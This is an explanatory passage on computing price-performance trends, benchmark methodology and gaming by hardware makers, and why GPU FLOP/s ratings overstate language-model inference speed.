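Newer data agree fairly well with Epoch's estimate. The Our World in Data series uses Epoch's current hardware database to track peak 32-bit performance per 2024 dollar for chips designed for AI or used to train large models. In Steven Ponce's chart of the same data, the best value rises from roughly 500 million FLOP/s per dollar for a 2008 gaming card to over 50 billion for one from 2022. That hundredfold gain in about 14 years is a doubling every 2.1 years. The rise is steepest after 2017.

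For NVIDIA's data-centre chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew 31.3 percent a year at 32 bits and 40.8 percent at 16 bits from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 2.5 and 2.0 years respectively. These figures use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, and they include tensor cores, which Epoch's 32-bit figures leave out. Memory capacity per dollar grew only 9.0 percent a year and memory bandwidth per dollar 7.8 percent, so they took eight and nine years to double.

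| Estimate | Hardware and period | Prices | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32 bits | Best-value cards, 2011–2020 | Street, adjusted | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 32 bits | Best-value cards, 2007–2020 | Launch, adjusted | 3.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-adds | Best-value cards, to 2020 | Street, adjusted | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 32 bits | All cards, 2006–2021 | No adjustment mentioned | 2.5 years |
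| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32 bits | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | Launch, unadjusted | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16 bits | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | Launch, unadjusted | 2.0 years |

A doubling time of 2.5 years is a reasonable summary of how 32-bit graphics card performance per dollar grew from 2006 to the early 2020s. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still used it as the current rate, but by then it was out of date for top gaming cards. Between the RTX 4090 in 2022 and the RTX 5090 in 2025, performance per dollar at launch prices improved by 1 or 2 percent, or about 8 percent after adjusting for inflation.

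Progress was faster in the twentieth century. In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus compiled a series of computing performance, in millions of instructions per second per dollar, that reaches back to calculation by hand. Epoch AI lists its doubling time as 1.6 years. At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar buys would grow by a factor of about 120,000 over the 27 years since the Power Mac G4. The factor would be 2,000 with a doubling time of 2.46 years, and only 39 with Bergal's doubling time of 5.1 years.

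### How economists measure it

Government statisticians have a harder version of this problem. Computers improve every year, so statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality.

The traditional solution is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. Since the model stays the same, so does its quality. This works as long as sellers cut the price of old models when better ones arrive. But if a $300 processor stays at $300 when one that is 40 percent faster goes on sale for the same price, the index shows no change, although a buyer now pays 29 percent less for each unit of speed.

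A hedonic index instead estimates what buyers pay for quality. The statistician takes many models, old and new, and fits an equation relating price to performance. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, applied this to Intel's desktop processors, fitting the following equation to each pair of neighboring years:

ln P = a + b ln S + d D

P is a processor's price and S is its score on the SPEC benchmark. D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b gives the premium for speed. The index uses the coefficient d because it gives the change in price between the two years for processors with the same score.

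The official index in the comparison is the US Producer Price Index for microprocessors, which was then a matched-model index. These are the average changes per year:

| Method | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, prices from a chip's first year | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
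| Hedonic, technical specifications, prices from a chip's first year | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The methods agree until 2004 and then diverge because Intel began cutting fewer of its list prices. It cut the list price of every desktop processor launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did the same for about 60 percent of those launched from 2004 to 2009, and for only about 20 percent of later ones. A matched-model index tracks price changes in individual processors, so it had very few changes to measure once most list prices stopped changing.

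Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had stopped discounting older chips or had only stopped listing the discounts, so they prefer prices from a chip's first year. If there were hidden discounts, the list prices of older chips are wrong, and if there were none, few people would have bought those chips at list price. The hedonic index that used technical specifications probably fell too slowly for another reason. It relied heavily on clock speed, which had stopped rising, so it missed most of the gains from better designs.

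The case against the official index is convincing, but the 42 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The estimated fall was 64 percent from 2010 to 2011 but averaged about 32 percent in the other three years. SPEC scores were also available for only about half of the processors. To check that this half was typical, the economists compared price trends for processors with and without scores, but they used a matched-model index, the method they argue had stopped working.

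In the regressions for 2009 to 2013, b is around 2.6, so a processor 10 percent faster sold for about 28 percent more. The price of a given speed fell 42 percent a year, but because price rose more steeply than speed, someone who spent the same amount every year gained only about 23 percent in speed (found by dividing each year's d by its b). The gain would have been 72 percent if price had been proportional to speed. At 23 percent a year, speed per processor doubles every 3.4 years. The economists' result is therefore much closer to the speed trends of the period than the headline figure suggests.

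The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official index, wrote in 2018 that the slowdown had coincided with a major manufacturer's change in pricing and that the Bureau needed a different method. In *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, Adams and Sawyer tested several hedonic indexes for processors whose prices change mostly when new models replace old ones. The Bureau now uses a hedonic model for desktop processors, which measures performance by PassMark scores, and plans to re-estimate it every quarter. In one estimate it published, quality-adjusted prices rose by 0.71 percent.

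If processors kept getting cheaper so quickly, the official price index for whole computers should have dropped quickly too, but it didn't. The three economists, quoted on this point in Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, suspected that the computer index had measurement problems of its own.

### Memory and graphics cards in 2025 and 2026

All these methods grew up around falling prices. In 2026, prices of memory and graphics cards rose steeply.

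A basic memory chip of the kind found in ordinary laptops cost $27.50 in October 2026, more than double its price a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). It was the nineteenth monthly record in a row. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all advanced memory, and they have been shifting production toward AI data centres, which leaves less for other buyers.

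Prices for finished memory modules rose even more. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* put 128 GB of DDR5, the current standard for PCs, at $3,399, which is nearly $27 per gigabyte, or about $850 for 32 GB. The doubling and the sixfold rise probably differ because they cover different products and dates, so neither figure is suitable as a general inflation rate for memory. TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever* reported that DDR4, the previous standard, also rose 24 percent in a quarter.

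The evidence is thinner for whole PCs. The laptop maker XMG raised its prices as notebook memory approached six times its earlier cost, and TechRadar's *This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs* reported that other components had become more expensive too. One small manufacturer's prices don't measure the whole market, but every PC maker has to buy memory.

Graphics cards carry their own memory, and *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) linked their rising prices to the same shortage. *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average* (Connor, 2026) found that at the start of September, cards cost 28 percent more than their list prices on average across ten countries, and the RTX 5090 cost 136 percent more. Two months later, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported a 35 percent rise in three months. TechSpot records the cheapest card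 in stock in each of ten countries, so many buyers pay more. On Epoch's old trend, a 35 percent rise cancels about a year of progress.

The table below shows the effect on three cards, using American prices and NVIDIA's 32-bit ratings. The October price of the RTX 5080 comes from Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026), and the November price of the RTX 5090 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

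| Card | Launch price | Price in October or November 2026 | Billion FLOP/s per dollar at launch | Billion FLOP/s per dollar in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | $249 | $420 | 53 | 31 |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $2,000 | 56 | 28 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $6,599 | 52 | 16 |

A dollar spent on any of these cards buys much less computing than it did at launch. The RTX 5090 is now worse value than the RTX 3090 was at its 2020 launch price, which gave 24 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or about 19 billion after inflation. At $420, the RTX 5050 gives roughly the same computing per dollar as the RTX 3060 did in 2021, after inflation, so buyers of low-end cards have gained almost nothing in five years. However, the American price of the RTX 5050 is unusually high, at 68 percent above list compared with a ten-country average of 41 percent. Few people could buy the older cards at their launch prices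 during the shortage of 2020 and 2021.

Even at $6,599, the RTX 5090 gives 27 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the 8800 GTX did in 2006, before adjusting for inflation. But that price lengthens the doubling time from 2.8 years to 4.2, which is closer to Bergal's 5.1 years than to Epoch's 2.46.

Intel's chief executive reportedly expects the memory shortage to last another two or three years. If the RTX 5090's price stayed where it is, NVIDIA would need to offer 3.3 times as much speed at that price to match the card's speed per dollar at launch. That would take a little over four years on Epoch's trend.

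## What do benchmark scores measure, and when do they mislead?

Most of the price-performance figures above use peak FLOP/s, which comes from a chip's data sheet. A benchmark is a fixed program or set of programs that people run on different machines to compare their speed. Its score depends on memory, cooling and software as well as the chip, so it is usually a better guide than peak FLOP/s to how fast a machine will run real programs. But the score only covers the programs in the test, and manufacturers can tune their products for those programs because they know them in advance.

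### What the main benchmarks run

| Benchmark | What it runs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whetstone | A loop of floating-point arithmetic and functions such as sine | "Whetstone instructions" per second |
| Dhrystone | A loop of whole-number arithmetic and text copying | Loops per second |
| Linpack | One system of linear equations | FLOP/s |
| SPEC CPU 2026 | 52 benchmarks, mostly taken from real programs | Speed relative to a reference machine |
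| Geekbench 7 | Short everyday tasks, such as editing photos | Points, with 2,500 for a reference machine |
| Cinebench 2026 | Rendering of 3D scenes | Points |
| PassMark | Short tests such as compression, encryption and sorting | Points |
| 3DMark | Scenes that resemble a game | Points based on frames per second |

Whetstone and Dhrystone are synthetic benchmarks, which do no useful work themselves but imitate the mix of operations in programs that do. Harold Curnow, of a British government computing unit, wrote Whetstone in 1972 to imitate scientific programs, using statistics on such programs from Brian Wichmann of the National Physical Laboratory. Reinhold Weicker's Dhrystone, from 1984, imitates operating systems and similar software and has no floating-point arithmetic. Chip makers often divide a Dhrystone result by 1,757, the score of a 1970s minicomputer, and call the quotient "DMIPS".

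Small loops run on almost anything, but their scores can mislead because a compiler, the program that translates source code into a processor's instructions, may leave out work that doesn't affect a program's output. SPEC, the non-profit corporation behind SPEC CPU, gives the example of a test that runs a loop a billion times. A compiler that skips the loop will look a billion times better than one that doesn't. Weicker revised Dhrystone in 1988 partly to keep compilers from skipping work in this way.

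Linpack tests computers on only one kind of real work, solving systems of linear equations. It began as a library of routines for this task, and its 1979 manual listed how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations. In HPL, the version used for the TOP500 ranking, testers choose the number of equations, usually enough to fill most of the computer's memory.

SPEC builds its benchmark suites from programs that people already use. The current suite, released on May 5 (SPEC, 2026), includes a chess engine, a Python interpreter, two compilers and a model of ocean currents. Testers compile the source code themselves, so a score reflects the compiler as well as the processor and memory.

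A full SPEC run takes hours, so reviewers of home computers tend to use quicker suites. The current version of Geekbench came out on July 23 and added tests of video encoding, speech recognition and game physics, according to MacRumors' *Geekbench 7 Launches With Redesigned Multi-Core and GPU Benchmarks* (2026). Cinebench uses the rendering software that its maker, Maxon, sells to 3D artists. Its current version is Cinebench 2026, according to a company announcement reprinted in Pabia's *Maxon Introduces Cinebench 2026* (2025).

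To measure gaming performance, reviewers either run 3DMark or play a fixed stretch of a real game and count frames. In Steel Nomad, a 3DMark test from 2024, the score is 100 times the average number of frames per second. But an average can hide stutter. If 99 frames take 10 milliseconds each and the next takes 110, the average is 91 frames per second, the same as if every frame took 11 milliseconds, but the player sees the picture freeze for about a tenth of a second. Many reviewers therefore also report the frame rate for the slowest 1 percent of frames.

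Frame counts can also mislead because software can now generate frames. When NVIDIA launched the RTX 5070 in January 2025, it claimed the card matched the RTX 4090, which has 2.7 times the peak 32-bit throughput. The claim relied on a feature that uses AI to generate up to three extra frames for each one the card renders. The extra frames make motion look smoother, but the game doesn't respond to the player any sooner.

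### How run times become a score

For each program in its speed suites, SPEC calculates a ratio:

ratio = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

The reference machine for SPEC CPU 2026 is a Lenovo server with a 2019 processor. It took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello. One tested machine took 2,956 seconds, so its ratio is 12.70. In the "rate" suites, which measure throughput, the tester runs several copies of a program at once and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies.

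The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios: multiply all n of them together and take the nth root. An ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, would be simpler, but it has a serious flaw. Suppose two machines, A and B, run three programs:

| Program | Time on A | Time on B | B's ratio, with A as reference | A's ratio, with B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 40 s | 10 s | 4.00 | 0.25 |
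| Rendering | 100 s | 200 s | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Spreadsheet | 60 s | 60 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | | | 1.83 | 1.08 |
| Geometric mean | | | 1.26 | 0.79 |

The reference machine always scores 1. By arithmetic mean, B leads 1.83 to 1 when A is the reference, but A leads 1.08 to 1 when B is the reference. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook passage, gives a more extreme example in which either machine can come out 5.05 times as fast as the other, depending on which is the reference.

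The geometric mean makes B 1.26 times as fast as A whichever of the two is the reference machine, since 1 ÷ 0.79 is also about 1.26. The choice of reference never affects the comparison, because the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators. The reference times therefore cancel when you divide B's score by A's.

### What the geometric mean leaves out

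Machine A finishes all three programs in 200 seconds. Machine B needs 270, yet the geometric mean makes B 26 percent faster.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argued against using the geometric mean to summarize benchmark results. He argued that one computer is faster than another if it finishes the same set of programs in less time, so a score should be inversely proportional to total run time. The geometric mean gives consistent answers, he wrote, but it is "consistently wrong". In one of his examples, two computers have the same geometric mean although one takes 1,001 seconds to run both test programs and the other takes 110. *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025) likewise criticizes SPEC because a machine with a higher index can take longer to run the programs.

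Smith preferred to add up the programs' running times. For speeds in FLOP/s, he recommended the harmonic mean, which equals total operations divided by total time when every program does the same number of operations.

But total time depends on how long the test's designers happened to make each program. A wins in the example because rendering is the longest job. If the designers had picked a picture that took a quarter of the time to render, the totals would be 125 seconds for A and 120 for B, and B would win. The geometric mean would be the same as before.

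Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the geometric mean is the right choice when a given percentage improvement matters equally whichever program it occurs in, as in a suite whose programs have no natural weights. He recommends the harmonic mean when the programs are parts of a single job that has to run from start to finish. He also argues that the choice of mean matters in practice. In SPEC results for more than 9,000 machines, he found a Supermicro server with a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, but the NEC server's harmonic mean was 19 percent higher.

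Nematallah seems right about published suites, because SPEC can't know what mix of programs each reader runs, but Smith is right about readers who know their own mix. For example, a studio that renders all day should buy machine A. No kind of average would show that B is four times as fast at one job and half as fast at another, so the individual results are worth looking at.

### Tuning for the test

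SPEC's first suite, from 1989, included matrix300, a program that multiplied tables of numbers. Compiler writers found a way to reorder its work so that the data stayed in the cache, a small, fast memory. Scores on matrix300 rose several-fold, while most other programs in the suite gained little. SPEC dropped matrix300 from the next version.

A similar, more recent case involved an Intel compiler. In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had attached a notice to thousands of published results. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, which converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put the number affected at more than 2,600. SPEC left those results in its database and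 only refused to publish new ones that used the optimization, so "invalidates" is too strong.

Speeding up a single program can noticeably raise an overall score. For one flagged result, from a Dell server, SPEC (2022) lists an overall score of 542 across ten programs and a score of 1,020 on the affected program. If the trick doubled that program's speed, the overall score without it would have been 542 divided by the tenth root of 2, or about 506, so the trick would have raised the overall score by 7 percent.

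Nobody outside Intel seems to have published the true size of the effect. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a flagged result with one for a newer Intel chip that had nearly the same core design and a higher clock rate, tested with a compiler without the trick. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on the XML one. The servers came from different makers, so this isn't a controlled test, but it is hard to think of another reason for that pattern. ServeTheHome estimated that the trick had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage.

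Graphics companies have done this too. In May 2003 Futuremark, which then made 3DMark, reported that NVIDIA's driver detected the test and skipped parts of scenes that the camera would never show. This would not work in a real game, where the player can turn the camera. After Futuremark changed the program to block the trick, one NVIDIA card's score fell by 24 percent. Futuremark later stopped calling this cheating.

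Phone makers can inflate benchmark scores without changing the benchmark program, by making phones run faster when a benchmark is open. AnandTech found in 2013 that the graphics chip in one version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran at 533 MHz in certain benchmarks but no faster than 480 MHz in games. In 2022, Primate Labs, the maker of Geekbench, removed several generations of Samsung's flagship phones from its rankings because their software slowed down many ordinary apps but not benchmarks. The phones did reach the speeds that the benchmarks measured, but owners couldn't get those speeds in many of the apps they used.

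The hardest case to judge, from 2026, is Intel's Binary Optimization Tool, which rewrites finished programs to suit particular Intel chips. It supported a short list of games and one other program, Geekbench. In *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool*, Poole (2026) warned that the tool raised some of the test's individual scores by up to 40 percent and overall scores by up to 8 percent. Primate Labs, where Poole works on Geekbench, then ran the test with and without the tool on an Intel laptop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT*, the overall score rose 5.5 percent, but one photo-processing score rose 28.5 percent.

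Primate Labs counted the instructions in that test to find out why. Over 100 runs, instructions that handle one value at a time fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion, and vector instructions rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance* quotes Primate Labs' explanation that BOT had converted single-value instructions into ones that handle eight values. This went well beyond the code reordering that Intel had described.

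In Intel's defense, the chip did do the work, and faster. HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* adds that Intel left the tool off by default and told reviewers that Geekbench was on its list of supported programs. The higher score would be fair if the tool sped up most programs, but a buyer's other software would almost never be on that list, so the score is very little help in predicting how fast that software will run. Primate Labs took this view, and Nasir reports in *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores* that Geekbench 6.7 marks such runs as invalid.

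### Tests that are too small or too parallel

A benchmark can also mislead without any tampering. If its data fit in the cache, it hardly uses main memory. For example, a test that repeatedly adds up a table of a million 64-bit numbers uses 8 MB of data. The 1999 Power Mac G4 had 1 MB of cache, so it would have to keep fetching numbers from main memory. Each processor in the Dell server above has 60 MB of shared cache and could hold the whole table. The Dell would be faster partly because it does arithmetic faster and partly because it wouldn't have to wait for main memory. With a table of a billion numbers, it would have to wait too.

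AMD's Ryzen 7 5800X3D, released in 2022, is a version of the 5800X with three times the level-3 cache and a slightly lower clock rate. Reviewers found it a little slower than the 5800X in Cinebench but much faster in many games, which need more data than the original's cache could hold. Someone who used Cinebench scores to choose between the two for gaming would have picked the 5800X, even though it was much slower in many games.

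Cinebench is also unusually good at using many cores, because each core can work on its own part of the picture. SPEC's rate suites go further by running separate copies of a program, which need not wait for each other. Sixteen copies on 16 cores can do almost 16 times as much work as one copy on one core, if the memory is fast enough. The program in the earlier Amdahl's law example, which must do 10 percent of its work in sequence, runs only 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores. Separate copies model a server with many users reasonably well, but a laptop with a single user poorly.

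Geekbench has moved closer to measuring how people use laptops. The version 6 press release, carried by TechPowerUp in 2023, announced that cores would share one task instead of each getting its own. In Wynne's *Geekbench 7 has been released*, Poole explains that version 7 runs a task on several cores only if real applications do. Web browsing, for example, is no longer in the multi-core test.

Owners of big workstations dislike this, since their extra cores add less to the score. The forum thread *Geekbench 6 released and calibrated against Core i7-12700* quotes Poole's reply that Primate Labs had seen workstation jobs that ran about as fast on 8 cores as on 16, and some that ran faster on 8 than on 64. People whose work uses every core can look at the individual tests that scale well. ServeTheHome's *Geekbench 7 is Out with a Major Overhaul* (2026) concludes that the new version suits phones,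 laptops and modest workstations but not servers.

### New versions and how to join them

Benchmarks have to change as programs do, so scores from one version can't be compared directly with scores from the next. Cinebench 2026 scores are not comparable with those from Cinebench 2024 or earlier, according to Digital Production's *Cinebench 2026* (2026). SPEC offers no formula for converting scores from SPEC CPU 2017 to its successor. Most machines score lower on the new suite simply because its reference machine is faster.

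Even a minor update to a benchmark can make a chip's new scores incomparable with its old ones. Geekbench 6.3 added support for a new set of matrix instructions, and chips with those instructions would score higher than before, according to the release notes quoted in the same forum thread. Other chips' scores stayed comparable.

The usual way to join two versions is to find machines that people have tested on both:

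k = geometric mean of (new score ÷ old score)

joined score = old score × k

Signal65's *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026) compares Geekbench versions 6.7.1 and 7 on four laptops. The multi-core score in version 7 was about 16, 4 and 2 percent higher on three of them and about 2 percent lower on the fourth. The geometric mean of 1.16, 1.04, 1.02 and 0.98 is 1.048, so an old score of 10,000 becomes 10,480 on the new scale.

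Testing only one of these laptops could have given a k anywhere from 0.98 to 1.16. With all four, the standard error, the typical error from testing so few machines, is still about 4 percent. More machines would shrink it, and SPEC's rules help supply them. SPEC was due to stop accepting CPU 2017 results in November 2026, and for the three months before that, anyone submitting one also had to submit a CPU 2026 result. Using the same machines on both sides of the comparison also avoids a change in the mix of machines tested, which probably caused PassMark's dip in early 2025.

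Hennessy and Patterson's chart of processor speed joins successive SPEC suites in this way. A series that starts in 1999 and reaches SPEC CPU 2026 needs four joins, between the suites of 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. If each join has an independent random error of 4 percent, the errors partly cancel, and the total error is about 4 × √4 = 8 percent.

Errors in the same direction are worse, and compiler tuning is a reason to expect some. By the time a suite retires, compiler writers have had years to tune for it but have barely started on its replacement. The join therefore links tuned scores on the old suite to untuned scores on the new one, and the next few years of tuning look like faster hardware. If this adds 5 percent at each of the four joins, the total error is about 22 percent (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

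That has little effect on a long trend. Removing the 22 percent lowers the rise since 1999 from 110-fold to 90-fold, and the growth rate from 19 to 18 percent a year. The effect on recent years is much larger. Processor speed now grows about 9 percent a year, so a 5 percent error at a join equals more than six months of progress.

The larger difficulty is that the 110-fold speedup from 1999 to 2026 combines measurements of how well each generation of machines ran the programs of its day. It doesn't come from running one program on both a 1999 computer and a 2026 computer, and many of the newer programs need more memory than a 1999 machine could hold. The speedup on any single program could be very different.

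### What a benchmark can show that a specification can't

Benchmark scores on the same hardware can depend heavily on software. Notebookcheck's *Geekbench 7 launches with CUDA support* (2026) reports that an RTX 4090 scores about 444,000 on Geekbench 7's graphics test through CUDA, NVIDIA's own programming system, and 252,000 through OpenCL, a more widely supported alternative. Switching from OpenCL to CUDA raises the score by 76 percent, nearly three times the percentage gain in peak 32-bit throughput from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090.

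A good benchmark also checks that the program's answers are correct. SPEC points out that a program that hits an error might finish in half the time because it skipped half the work.

A valid benchmark result shows a speed that the machine reached. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine reached 80 percent of its peak on Linpack but less than 1 percent on HPCG. Nobody could have worked this out from its specifications without running both tests.

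## Why does a chip's rated FLOP/s differ from the work it does?

An RTX 5090 that writes text for one person with a 32-billion-parameter language model does about 7 trillion operations a second. Its 32-bit rating is 104.8 trillion, and NVIDIA advertises 3,352 trillion. The card spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and a FLOP/s rating doesn't measure memory performance. Several groups now publish measures of speed on AI work that take memory into account, and the results can differ greatly from FLOP/s ratings. On one measure, a recent server chip scores about 25 times as high as an older one, although its arithmetic rating is only 2.5 times as high.

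### The roofline model

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published the roofline model in 2009. It gives the highest speed a program can reach on a chip, using two numbers from the data sheet and one property of the program:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, this limit slopes upward and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof.

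Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can add two long lists of 32-bit numbers. For each addition, the chip reads two numbers and writes one, which moves 12 bytes. The RTX 5090 can move 1,792 billion bytes a second, so it can do at most 149 billion additions a second, however many arithmetic units it has. That is 0.14 percent of its 32-bit peak.

Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers falls on the flat part. It takes 2 trillion operations on 300 million numbers, which fill 1.2 GB. If each number moves only once, the chip does about 1,700 operations per byte. The RTX 5090 needs only 58 to keep its 32-bit units busy, so peak FLOP/s is the limit here. This is also why the supercomputer LineShine came much closer to its peak on Linpack, which is mostly table multiplication, than on HPCG, which is more like adding lists.

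The result is only an upper limit. A program can fall well short of it if, for example, it fetches data in an inefficient order or waits for another chip.

### A language model on one graphics card

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that for every token the chip has to read all the weights, plus the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far.

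At 4 bits each, 32 billion weights take up 16 GB. Leaving out the KV cache, the RTX 5090 can read them this many times a second:

1,792 GB/s ÷ 16 GB = 112

One user can therefore get at most 112 tokens a second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 64 billion operations. At 112 tokens a second, the card does 7.2 trillion operations a second, which is 7 percent of its 32-bit peak and under 2 percent of its 16-bit peak. Real speeds are lower, partly because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and no program uses the full bandwidth.

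The same division works for other machines:

| Machine | Peak at 32 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling for a 16 GB model (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9950X | 4.4 | 90 | 6 |
| GeForce RTX 3090 | 35.6 | 936 | 59 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 82.6 | 1,008 | 63 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 1,792 | 112 |

The RTX 4090 increased rated FLOP/s by 132 percent over its predecessor, while the RTX 5090 increased it by only 27 percent. But for someone running a language model at home, the 5090 was the bigger improvement. It raised the maximum text-generation speed by 78 percent, compared with 8 percent for the 4090.

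All four machines can hold the model, but the RTX 5070, the most common card in Valve's November survey, has only 12 GB of memory and can't. Its owner could keep 10 GB of the weights on the card and the other 6 GB in the PC's main memory, where the CPU would process them at 90 GB/s. Each token would then take 15 milliseconds for the weights on the card and 67 for the rest, so the PC would generate about 12 tokens a second. A card with the same bandwidth and enough memory could reach 42. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need 64 GB, twice what the RTX 5090 has.

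Many recent large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. They need less bandwidth than the calculation above suggests, but just as much memory, because the next token might need any of the weights.

### Serving many users at once

A server can produce tokens for several users in one pass. It reads each weight once and uses it for everyone, so the operations per byte rise with the number of users. With 4-bit weights, the chip does 4 operations per byte for one user and 232 for 58 users. With 58 users, the RTX 5090 reaches its 16-bit peak of 419 trillion FLOP/s. In theory it would produce about 6,500 tokens a second in total, and each user would still get nearly 112.

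The KV cache limits how many users a chip can serve at once, because each user needs a separate one. A typical 32-billion-parameter model might have 64 layers and store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each. That makes 262,144 bytes per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The RTX 5090 has 16 GB left after loading the weights, enough for at most six such conversations.

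| Users, each with 10,000 tokens of context | Data read per step (GB) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 84 | 169 |
| 6 | 31.7 | 57 | 339 |

The card runs out of memory at six users, long before it reaches its arithmetic limit. *Heterogeneous Computing*, a 2026 paper on hardware for AI agents, argues more generally that workloads differ in how much memory capacity and bandwidth they need for a given amount of arithmetic, and the roofline formula has no term for memory capacity.

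Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* describes a late 2024 test in which the software company dstack ran Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, on eight AMD MI300X chips and on eight NVIDIA H100s. The AMD server produced about 1,970 tokens a second and the NVIDIA server 643. The AMD server was faster, despite its less mature software, because the H100s had no memory left to serve users in batches.

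Arithmetic speed does matter for reading a prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them together and reuse each weight thousands of times. A 10,000-token prompt for the 32-billion-parameter model takes at least 640 trillion operations, or about a second and a half at the card's 16-bit peak. A FLOP/s rating therefore predicts the wait for the first word better than the speed of the words after it.

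Operators of AI services have to choose between total output and speed for each user. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, publishes measurements of this trade-off. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed these results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters:

| Chip | Tokens/s per chip when each user gets 75 tokens/s | Tokens/s per chip when each user gets 100 tokens/s |
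|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 255 | 117 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 247 | 193 |
| AMD MI355X | 91 | 57 |

At 75 tokens a second per user, the B200 is slightly ahead of the newer B300, but at 100 the B300 is far ahead. Part of the reversal may come from software, since the two chips were tested with different programs to serve the model. But any single figure for either chip still depends on the speed per user chosen.

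### How ratings grow faster than useful work

The table below gives four ratings for the RTX 5090. The third column shows how many tokens per second each rating would allow if arithmetic were the only limit on the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Rating | Trillion operations/s | Tokens/s by arithmetic alone | Tokens/s that memory allows one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, ordinary lanes | 104.8 | 1,600 | 112 |
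| 16 bits, tensor cores | 419 | 6,500 | 112 |
| 4 bits, tensor cores | 1,676 | 26,200 | 112 |
| 4 bits, tensor cores, counting skipped zeros | 3,352 | 52,400 | 112 |

The highest rating is 32 times the lowest, and the speed for one user is the same in every row.

The step from the first row to the second comes partly from matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. An ordinary lane fetches new numbers for each multiply-add. A matrix unit loads two small blocks of numbers and multiplies every row of one by every column of the other, so it uses each number several times and devotes less of its area and power to moving data. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025) summarizes an Epoch AI study in which 16-bit matrix units were about ten times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on AI chips, but on the RTX 5090 they are only four times as fast. These units only speed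 up programs that multiply matrices.

Lower precision accounts for most of the rest, and it does bring real gains. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the data to a quarter, so the ceiling for one user rises fourfold. That gain comes from storage, though. An RTX 3090 has no 4-bit floating-point units and gets the same speed-up, because it can store the weights in 4 bits and expand them just before multiplying. Shorter numbers also make the model's answers slightly less accurate, and how much less depends on the model and on the method of rounding. (The current American export rules multiply a chip's operations per second by the bit length, which cancels out much of this growth in ratings.)

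The last doubling, which comes from sparsity, is the hardest to justify. It applies only if half of the weights in each small group are zero. Developers have to set those weights to zero and then usually retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. Few published models are released this way, so most owners of the card will never get the doubled rate.

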